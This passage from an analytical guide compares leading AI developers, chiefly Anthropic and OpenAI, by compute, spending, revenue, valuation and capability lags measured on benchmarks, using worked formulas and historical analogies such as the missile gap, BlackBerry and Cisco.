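The share doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. It reaches 84% after five years and would pass 100% after 5.6 years, which is impossible. Well before then, the two would have to grow more slowly or pay for a much larger chip industry.

The result is sensitive to the growth rates. According to Epoch AI, the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's total compute also grew 2.5-fold a year while the two leaders' compute kept quadrupling each year, their share would double in about a year and a half.

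### What spending adds

Spending figures are more current than chip counts. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and data centers in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue, or $9.9 billion, on compute.

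OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it kept to that plan and grew steadily, it was spending at a rate of about $55 billion a year in the third quarter, compared with almost $40 billion for Anthropic. At the growth rates that You gives, Anthropic would catch up in about a year. That would require enough revenue and investment to pay for the compute.

The same spending can buy very different amounts of compute. In October 2026 Google began renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. If these are Nvidia's newer chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying around $4.50 per H100e per hour. A survey of long-term contracts in August 2025 implied prices between $1.30 and $1.60, and Google's own chips may cost it less than $1. If so, a dollar spent on its own chips would buy over four times as much compute as a dollar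 spent on the SpaceX rental.

Anthropic's spending also includes $1.25 billion a month for computing power rented from SpaceX, which is well over a third of its third-quarter total. If that price was also high, Anthropic has gained less on OpenAI in chips than in spending.

### Does more compute mean more power?

Compute has some clear advantages as a proxy for power. Chips and power supplies leave traces in suppliers' accounts and on satellite images, so a developer would struggle to hide a large data center. A rival also can't quickly build one to match, because it needs chips, electricity and a site at the same time. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is fast for construction but slow compared with the release of new models.

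Compute also passes a modest backtest. The three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 made the three models that Artificial Analysis ranked highest in November 2026. Picking three of the five developers at random would have had a one in ten chance of being right. But Anthropic's model ranked first even though Anthropic didn't have the most compute, and compute also didn't predict that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in revenue. Compute seems to be a better indicator of who can compete at the frontier than of who will win.

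Compute is slow to build for the world as a whole, but a single developer with money can get it quickly if another is willing to give it up. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equaled nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using in December.

SpaceX evidently valued the rent more than what its own laboratory could do with the chips. An analyst who treated SpaceX's chip holdings as a sign of strength in AI would have been misled. But the deal is also evidence that compute matters, because Anthropic was willing to pay up to $15 billion a year for it and to depend on a competitor. SpaceXAI also continued to compete. SpaceX had expanded so quickly that about 1.1 million H100e remained for its laboratory in mid-2026, before Google's rental began.

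Deals like this can also make historical data misleading. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, even in the rows for 2024 and early 2025, when Anthropic had no access to it. Anyone backtesting a measure of compute needs to know who was using the chips at the time.

A more fundamental objection is that capability also depends on efficiency. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms have contributed more than additional compute to recent gains in capability. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world when they came out. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from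 earlier models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but what Anthropic did afterward raised the score on its index of capabilities from 130 for 3.5 to 133 for 3.6 and 140 for 3.7.

This evidence counts heavily against judging a model by its training compute, but less against measuring a developer's whole fleet. At a third of its peak speed, the fleet Anthropic was using in December 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. Most of a developer's compute therefore goes to other things, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Researchers find better algorithms through experiments, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

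More efficient training methods let a smaller developer train a model that once required many more chips. But when a method spreads, the larger developer can use it too, and some methods save more compute at larger scales. How much a method helps the smaller developer catch up depends on whether the larger one already has it.

### Announced capacity and the missile gap

The most publicized figures are usually plans. OpenAI has forecast internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue was a small fraction of that. Cloud companies' capital spending is also a poor guide to the compute they have now. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts that spending at nearly $700 billion for the year, but notes that some of it pays for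 leases and power contracts for future capacity, or for maintaining existing systems.

American intelligence agencies made a serious mistake of this kind between 1957 and 1961. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In December, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have ten missiles ready by mid-1959, 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 within two or three years. The analysts had little evidence of missiles at launch sites and were projecting what Soviet industry could produce if the government pushed it.

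Politicians including John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. By August 1960, the US Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 50 missiles in mid-1961, the CIA expected 150, and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, expected 200.

In September 1961, American analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, while the United States already had several dozen intercontinental missiles. The Soviet missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Khrushchev had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. The analysts had been roughly right about how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but had misjudged how many the government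 would order.

An analyst can avoid the same error by recording planned, contracted and operating compute in separate columns, with a date for each entry. Capacity should move from one column to the next only when evidence supports the move. For a data center, that evidence might be a power connection, a satellite image of working cooling equipment or the operator's accounts. The analyst should also ask who supplied each number and why, since a developer that is raising money has a reason to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did.

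AI developers' plans deserve more weight than the Soviet projections, because a developer that has signed a contract for chips usually has to pay for them, whereas the Soviet government had made no commitment to build 500 missiles. But the developer may rent the chips to a rival when they arrive, as SpaceX did.

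## Reading revenue and valuations

AI developers pay for compute with money from customers, investors and lenders. Revenue measures what customers already pay, while a valuation reflects what investors think the company will earn later. Both are easy to misread because companies can count the same sales in several ways and a valuation may rest on a single negotiated sale of shares.

### Run rate and reported revenue

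Anthropic had a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, gives its revenue for the whole year as $4.6 billion. Both figures are right. The run rate describes the pace of sales in December, and Anthropic was selling far less in January. If a company's revenue grows g-fold over a year at a steady percentage rate, then:

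Year-end run rate ÷ revenue for the year = ln(g) ÷ (1 − 1/g)

For a company growing 10% a year, the run rate is 1.05 times the past year's revenue, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters. The ratio is 1.39 for a company that doubles in a year and 2.56 for one that grows tenfold. Comparing run rates therefore overstates how much the faster-growing company has earned relative to the other. The run rate is the better guide to how much each can spend next year.

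Run rate also has no standard definition. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment for investors in private companies, notes that some companies annualize recent revenue and others annualize recent bookings, which are orders customers have placed but may not have paid for.

OpenAI's figures caused a dispute of this kind in the fall of 2026. In late September the press put its annualized revenue at $70 billion, based on information given to investors. In October the Financial Times saw documents that put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Quarterly revenue provides a check on both figures. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that OpenAI took in about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September.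 That would leave $2.1 billion a month for July and August, less than the second quarter's average of $2.2 billion, so sales would have had to fall for two months and then almost triple. A run rate of $50 billion leaves $2.9 billion a month for July and August, which fits steady growth.

Anthropic's reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July implies revenue of about $5.4 billion for that month. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, so revenue in August and September averaged about $5.8 billion a month, only 7% more than in July. If the July figure was accurate, Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply by late summer, although its revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than for the previous one.

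### Sales through other companies

Anthropic counts the cloud companies' cut of its sales as revenue, while OpenAI leaves it out in some channels, but both methods give the same profit. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $30, and running the model costs $40. The developer reports revenue of $100 if it includes the cloud company's cut (gross booking) or $70 if it doesn't (net booking), and has $30 left either way. An analyst who doesn't know how much a developer sells through partners can therefore compare operating profits in dollars, but not revenue or profit margins.

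Revenue is a poor way to compare either company with Google. Pejic notes that Google sells much of its AI to businesses as part of its office software and cloud services, so there is no separate figure for that revenue. Revenue works best for comparing developers that sell little besides AI.

The revenue gap between leading Chinese and American developers may also exaggerate the difference in their power. If the six leading Chinese firms earned a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined in the third quarter, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, they took in about $2.7 billion, or $450 million each on average. Anthropic averaged almost $600 million a quarter in the first half of 2025, so the average Chinese firm is well over a year behind it in sales. That is a serious weakness for a company that has to buy chips with its own earnings. But revenue doesn't measure the use of models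 that people download for free, and a firm with a rich parent company or state support can spend more than it earns.

### Operating results, net losses and commitments

Anthropic added third-quarter results to its stock market filing on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Operating profit or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented on expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

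Fortune reported in November that the net loss for the same quarter was $23.3 billion. The difference was larger in the first half of the year, when the operating loss was $0.7 billion and the net loss was $80.7 billion. Most of that difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, the lender's claim grows, and the company has to record the increase as a loss.

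Amazon's notes show how large the effect can be. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $42.2 billion in April, based on a February funding round that valued the company at $380 billion. In May, new investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including their money (Fortune, 2026), or $900 billion without it. If few other shares were issued in between, Amazon's notes gained about $58 billion in value. Anthropic would have to record that amount as a loss without paying out any cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's actual cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion. A net loss of this kind is a sign that investors have become more optimistic about a company.

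Operating losses can also be misleading to compare. OpenAI told investors that its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, but that figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's $567 million loss includes share-based pay, so the comparable figure for OpenAI is $13.5 billion. Only that figure gives Pejic's ratio of 24 to one.

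| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter, after share-based pay | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | +11% | −109% |

OpenAI needed about $13 billion more than Anthropic from sources other than customers, though some of that was shares rather than cash. This difference is more useful than the ratio of 24, because Anthropic's result is so close to zero that small changes in it produce huge changes in the ratio. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had no loss to divide by.

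Revenue per dollar of compute is a better net measure. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. These figures include the cost of training new models. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute, so the figure fell to about $1.71. If OpenAI kept to its spending plan, it earned around 73 cents. Anthropic can therefore pay for its current chips out of sales, while OpenAI needs investors to pay for part of its compute.

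Anthropic's future bills are much larger. According to Rijo, it has committed to spend $895.4 billion over about two decades, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

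The total probably overstates how firmly Anthropic is bound, since some contracts are easier to end than others. Its contracts with SpaceX, for example, have a 90-day notice period, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). An analyst should list commitments by the year payment is due and by the cost of canceling, because a single total doesn't show whether the company could survive a bad year.

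### A revenue forecast, tested

In early 2026, Epoch AI compared how fast Anthropic and OpenAI had grown since each passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If those trends continued, Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026.

Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, because growth usually slows as companies get larger. Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, and both companies reportedly expected slower growth than the trends implied. A commenter on the post thought Anthropic would be lucky to catch up by the end of the year.

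The doubt about growth rates mattered a great deal to the date. If a smaller company with revenue A grows a-fold a year, and a larger one with revenue B grows b-fold, the smaller one catches up after t years:

t = ln(B/A) ÷ ln(a/b)

Anthropic began 2026 with a run rate of about $9 billion. OpenAI had passed $25 billion by February, which suggests about $20 billion at the start of the year. With tenfold growth, Anthropic would need nine months to catch up, slightly longer than Epoch AI's trend lines implied. With sevenfold growth, it would need about 13 months.

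Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter. It was about $1 billion lower than OpenAI's in the first quarter and almost $5 billion higher in the second. A smooth line through the reported run rates puts the crossover in April. The companies' different accounting methods don't change which quarter it happened in. Under OpenAI's old method of counting sales through Microsoft, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would have been about $9.5 billion, still well above OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

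The forecast was right about the order but too low for Anthropic's growth rate. OpenAI's run rate rose from $25 billion in February to $50 billion at the end of September, or about 3.3-fold a year, almost exactly its earlier trend. Anthropic's run rate rose sevenfold in seven months, much faster than the trend Epoch AI had considered aggressive.

At the start of the year, OpenAI had more compute and revenue than Anthropic. It had also spent more, as Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. But Anthropic's revenue was growing faster, which suggests that analysts should track revenue growth as well as total revenue.

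Extrapolating past growth soon gives absurd results. Tenfold annual growth from $9 billion would give Anthropic $90 billion at the end of 2026, $900 billion a year later and $9 trillion the year after that. Growth has already slowed. Cape Fear Advisors note that the third quarter was the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before. Anthropic grew by 47% that quarter and OpenAI by almost 50%, so extrapolating the latest trends no longer implies a change in their ranking. OpenAI's run rate then stayed near $50 billion through November, so even its third-quarter growth is a doubtful basis for a forecast.

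### What a valuation measures

A company's valuation is the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares. In theory, investors pay for the profits they expect, and discount later profits more heavily because they have to wait for them:

Value = profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand. Anthropic's offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Suppose investors want 10% a year and expect no payouts for ten years. The company must be worth 1.5 × 1.1^10, or about $3.9 trillion, by then. If its shares then trade at 25 times annual profit, it must earn about $156 billion a year, more than Alphabet earned in 2025.

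If investors demand a 12% return instead of 10%, the same expected profits are worth $1.25 trillion today. A rise in interest rates can therefore cut a valuation by a sixth even if nobody's opinion of the company changes.

A valuation also averages over very different futures. Leaving aside the discount for waiting, investors might pay $1.5 trillion for a company that is almost certain to be worth that much, or for one with a 15% chance of being worth $10 trillion and an 85% chance of being worth nothing. The two companies would have the same valuation, but someone worried about a decisive strategic advantage would care far more about the second.

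Profit and power can also diverge. If governments depend on a developer but control its prices, that developer might have a lot of influence and a modest valuation.

### Funding rounds and share prices

In a funding round, a few investors negotiate a price for new shares, and the headline valuation applies that price to all the company's shares. The new shares are often worth more than ordinary shares because they come with a right to get money back first if the company is sold, so the headline figure tends to be too high. It also becomes outdated between rounds. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in its February round to $965 billion in its May round, and an analyst who looked it up in early May would have found the February figure.

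A public share price is more current and reflects the views of many more people, including those who bet against the company. But it moves for reasons that have little to do with power. According to Pejic, Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in one week, partly because they were added to a stock index and partly because of news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. That added about $500 billion to the company's valuation. Only about 6% of its shares were sold in the offering, so trading in a small part of the company sets the price for all of it.

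OpenAI's valuation is harder to measure because it has no public share price. In March it reported that it was heading toward a valuation of $852 billion after a $122 billion funding round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Pejic describes the November figure as a reduced target. It should count as an asking price until investors have paid it.

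At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would be worth 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's offering price valued it at 22 times. OpenAI was asking private investors to pay more per dollar of sales than public investors had paid for Anthropic, despite OpenAI's much larger losses. Private investors might reasonably pay more if they expect ChatGPT's huge audience to bring in much more advertising revenue. The higher multiple could also mean that private investors are slower to lower their prices. The Information's *The Anthropic-OpenAI Valuation Gap* took the two valuations as proof of a widening gap in sentiment between public and private investors.

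### How much Anthropic raised

Press reports give several totals for Anthropic's offering, including Pejic's $107 billion, and the company's announcements explain the difference. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion, and arranged to sell another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, for a total of $107.3 billion. The banks that ran the offering also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) reported raising $93.5 billion from the public part and $119.5 billion overall.

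The right figure for measuring Anthropic's resources is slightly lower because existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares and kept the proceeds. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from the private sale, or $117.6 billion before fees.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand before the offering at $131 billion, about the same as the $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet. The offering therefore nearly doubled Anthropic's reserves. Pejic argues that Anthropic now has access to public capital that OpenAI lacks, and that OpenAI is trapped because a listing would probably value it below its private target. That is a real disadvantage, but OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March, slightly more than Anthropic's offering, so a developer can raise a comparable sum without a listing.

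### How a valuation buys compute

When a developer sells shares to pay for compute, a high valuation lets its existing owners give up less of the company. Anthropic's owners gave up about 8% to raise $117.6 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At February's valuation of $380 billion, they would have given up 31%. The founders also kept control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single special share with 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, held by a company the co-founders own. The shares that suppliers bought have almost no votes.

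Those suppliers include Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and TSMC, which design or make AI chips. They have a reason to invest that other shareholders lack, because Anthropic will spend much of the money on chips. A supplier may therefore pay more per share than an investor with nothing to sell, which is another reason to read a private valuation with care when suppliers are among the buyers.

Suppliers also lend to developers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that let Anthropic pay chip rent with debt instead of cash. The 9% interest is added to the debt, so a dollar of rent becomes two dollars of debt after about eight years. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic misses them, it could lose that money just when it needs it.

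Outside lenders will also finance chips, especially if a supplier takes part of the risk. Epoch AI examined $34.5 billion of debt behind Google-designed chips for Anthropic. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom has agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit, if Anthropic stops paying.

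The interest rates indicate how much lenders trusted Anthropic's own promise to pay. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year. Epoch AI cautions that Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference, because the lenders who accepted the lower rate also get repaid first. Other lenders provided $15.2 billion for the data centers, with Google covering some of the risk.

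Lenders and suppliers arranged much of this before Anthropic's sales took off. Anthropic financed chips against the revenue it expected to earn by using them. This can become a feedback loop in which a leading developer uses its success to finance its next lead. The loop can also run in reverse. If investors lose confidence, the developer has to give up more shares for each chip, and suppliers may stop lending it their credit.

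An estimate of financing capacity should therefore have three parts: cash on hand, what the developer could raise by selling shares below today's price, and what it could borrow without a supplier's guarantee. Guaranteed loans should be listed separately, because the supplier can decline to guarantee the next one.

### BlackBerry, Cisco and Character.AI

Revenue can keep rising long after a company has lost its technical lead. Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry, had sales of $3.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in March 2007. Apple began selling the iPhone that June. Over the next four years Research In Motion's annual sales rose to $6.0 billion, $11.1 billion, $15.0 billion and $19.9 billion. They then fell to $6.8 billion by fiscal 2014.

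An analyst should compare a developer's growth with that of its market, because a company in a fast-growing market can sell more every year and still lose ground. BlackBerry's unit sales rose by 38% in 2010, but the smartphone market grew by 72%, and the research firm Gartner found that BlackBerry's share fell from 20% to 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue rose by 48% in the third quarter of 2026, so a competitor whose AI sales grew by 30% that quarter was falling behind them.

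BlackBerry's share price was an earlier sign of its decline than its sales were. In early 2011, at the end of its best year for sales, the shares were worth less than half of their 2008 peak. The financial crisis caused much of the initial fall, but the shares never recovered as Apple's did.

Share prices can be badly wrong too. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, briefly became the world's most valuable company, at more than $500 billion, or roughly 200 times its annual profit. By October 2002 its shares had lost almost 90% of their value, although its sales were $18.9 billion in both fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2002. The shares did not regain their peak until December 2025, by which time annual sales had tripled. Investors were right that the internet would be enormous and that Cisco would remain a leading supplier, but wrong about how much profit that would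 bring and how soon.

An inflated share price gives a company real power while it lasts. Cisco used its shares to buy dozens of companies, and it kept them after the crash. Anthropic would likewise keep the $117.6 billion from its offering even if its shares lost 90% of their value the next day. A mistaken valuation can therefore have lasting effects on who owns the chips.

Character.AI, which runs character and companion chatbots, shows how little a private valuation may be worth in a crisis. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Google hired its founders in 2024 and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a license to its technology. Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In December, the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform at auction, about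 3% of the 2023 valuation. The sale was subject to court approval.

Investors in 2023 were paying for a growing company that still had its founders, while the bidder in 2026 was paying for a product the founders had left. Much of the original value may have moved to Google instead of disappearing. Still, the billion-dollar figure was a poor basis for ranking developers after 2024, because the company no longer existed in the same form.

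### What each number is good for

Revenue growth deserves more weight than the level of revenue in judging a developer's strategic power. Valuation matters mainly because it affects how much compute the developer can buy.

| Figure | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| Run rate | Dating a change in the order of two developers, if both calculate it the same way |
| Reported revenue | Comparing what developers that sell mainly AI earned over the same period, and checking their run rates |
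| Operating result | Estimating how much a developer needs from investors and lenders |
| Net loss | Very little, until someone removes the changes in the value of notes |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | Judging whether sales can pay for the chips a developer already uses |
| Commitments | Estimating future access to compute and how badly a drop in sales would hurt |
| Funding-round valuation | Recording what investors paid on one date, and how much of the company they got for it |
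| Public share price | Estimating how much a developer could raise now |

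## Measuring the gap in model capability

The most direct way to compare two developers is to give their models the same tests. Scores measure what a developer can already do, unlike chips and cash, which indicate what it might do later. But it is hard to judge what a five-point gap means for power without converting it into the number of months one developer's models lag behind the other's.

### Three instruments

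The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the simplest of the main instruments. The firm runs each model through nine sets of tests and averages the results on a scale from 0 to 100. However, the average changes whenever the firm replaces tests that have become too easy. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on an old version of the index, but the two tied at 53 on the version in use in September.

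Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, copes better with changing tests because it also estimates how hard each test is. It assumes that a model has a capability C, and that a benchmark (a standard test) has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores rise with capability:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the available results at once, so it can compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. It set the arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, those models should score about 80% and 71%, respectively.

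Since November, Epoch AI has also published the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being better than Claude Opus 5.5, whose score rounds to the same number, and a 99% chance of being better than Fable 5.1, which scores three points lower. A three-point gap on the index can therefore be enough to make the order of two models nearly certain.

The evaluation group METR measures capability in working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

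P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and β is 0.86, the model completes 36% of 54-hour tasks and 80% of 5.5-hour tasks. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean people can leave the model alone with a task of that length.

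METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but long tasks are expensive to test because people have to spend days on each one.

### From points to months

To calculate a lag, an analyst finds the date when the leader first reached the follower's score and counts the days since then. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. The first closed model on public release to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1:

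Lag = December 3 − September 1 = 93 days

The measured lag depends on which release date the analyst uses for the follower. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, when the lag was 64 days. But customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's own service since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was 52 days. The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so measuring it just after a release makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

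Sometimes the follower's score falls between those of two of the leader's models. On a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 a score of 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 and came out on March 5, and GPT-5.5 scored 162 and came out 49 days later. If the frontier rose steadily in between, it reached 160 three fifths of the way through:

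March 5 + 0.6 × 49 days ≈ April 3

Lag on October 16 = 196 days, or about 6.4 months

That agrees with the six to seven months reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting from GPT-5.5 would give 5.8 months, and counting from GPT-5.4 would give 7.4.

Unlike a gap in points, a lag doesn't depend on how an index spaces its scores. If Artificial Analysis stretched the top of its scale, the 31 points between Kimi and Fable 5.2 might become 50, but Kimi's lag on December 3 would still be 93 days. The lag would change only if the order of the models changed. Months are also the same unit on every index, and a lag measures how long the leader has something that nobody else can offer, which matters for power.

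However, the same lag means a larger gap in capability when the leader is improving faster. If time horizons double every D months, a leader that is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as its follower can. At today's pace, a three-month lead means tasks 1.8 times as long. At the seven-month doubling time that METR found in early 2025, it would have meant tasks 1.3 times as long.

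### Why the lag is longer in cybersecurity

Timing explains part of the difference between Raschka's three months and Barry's six to seven. Barry's figure dates from October 16, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that the model cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to three. The general lag must also have been longer in mid-October.

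The measured gap also depends on the type of task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a shorter lag on narrow tasks than on tasks with many steps. Breaking into a computer network takes many steps, so small weaknesses compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a chain of 30 steps 55% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it only 21% of the time.

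An assessment by CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, supports this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The exact gap in months is less certain, because some scores on Epoch AI's cyber index come from only a few tests.

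### How the scores mislead

Saturated tests hide a leader's advantage. According to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, so even a much better model could hardly score higher. Under Epoch AI's formula, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra would score only 0.3 percentage points apart on a benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1. The usual sign of saturation is a cluster of models near the maximum score, and the remedy is a harder test. In Epoch AI's trials with the video game Slay the Spire, the best models won more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, two OpenAI models won 17% and 20%, and the others won almost none.

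Tuning a model to a test raises its score without making it more useful. Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, or on similar ones, but they can't easily do so when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public and eight private benchmarks, and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Private tests might also be harder in other ways, but a difference this large is a good reason to trust a lag more when it is measured on questions the follower has never seen.

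Scores also depend on how much time and money the tester spends on each question. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to score 65 on the Intelligence Index. It also produced almost four times as much text as the median model. A cheaper model given the same budget might do better than its published score. OpenAI reports both time and accuracy for a computer-use test. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, and its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. This is a real improvement because the newer model did better in less time.

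A score achieved through high spending can mislead an analyst studying market share, where the relevant comparison is at prices customers will pay. For strategic power, that score may be the right one, since a developer can run its best model at full effort on its own research. At list prices, a million tasks at $26.54 each would cost $26.5 million, less than 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter.

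A follower can also close the gap by training on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all acted against it in 2026. According to 佘, Chinese developers then released no major flagship model for about two months, and critics took this as proof that they had depended on copying. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, and 佘 argues that the release of K3.1 Pro despite the new defenses refutes the critics. The release is evidence against the strongest version of their claim, but Moonshot could have collected useful data before the defenses were in place. If followers rely on copying, the lag partly reflects how well the leader guards its models, and it could lengthen suddenly when the leader blocks the copying.

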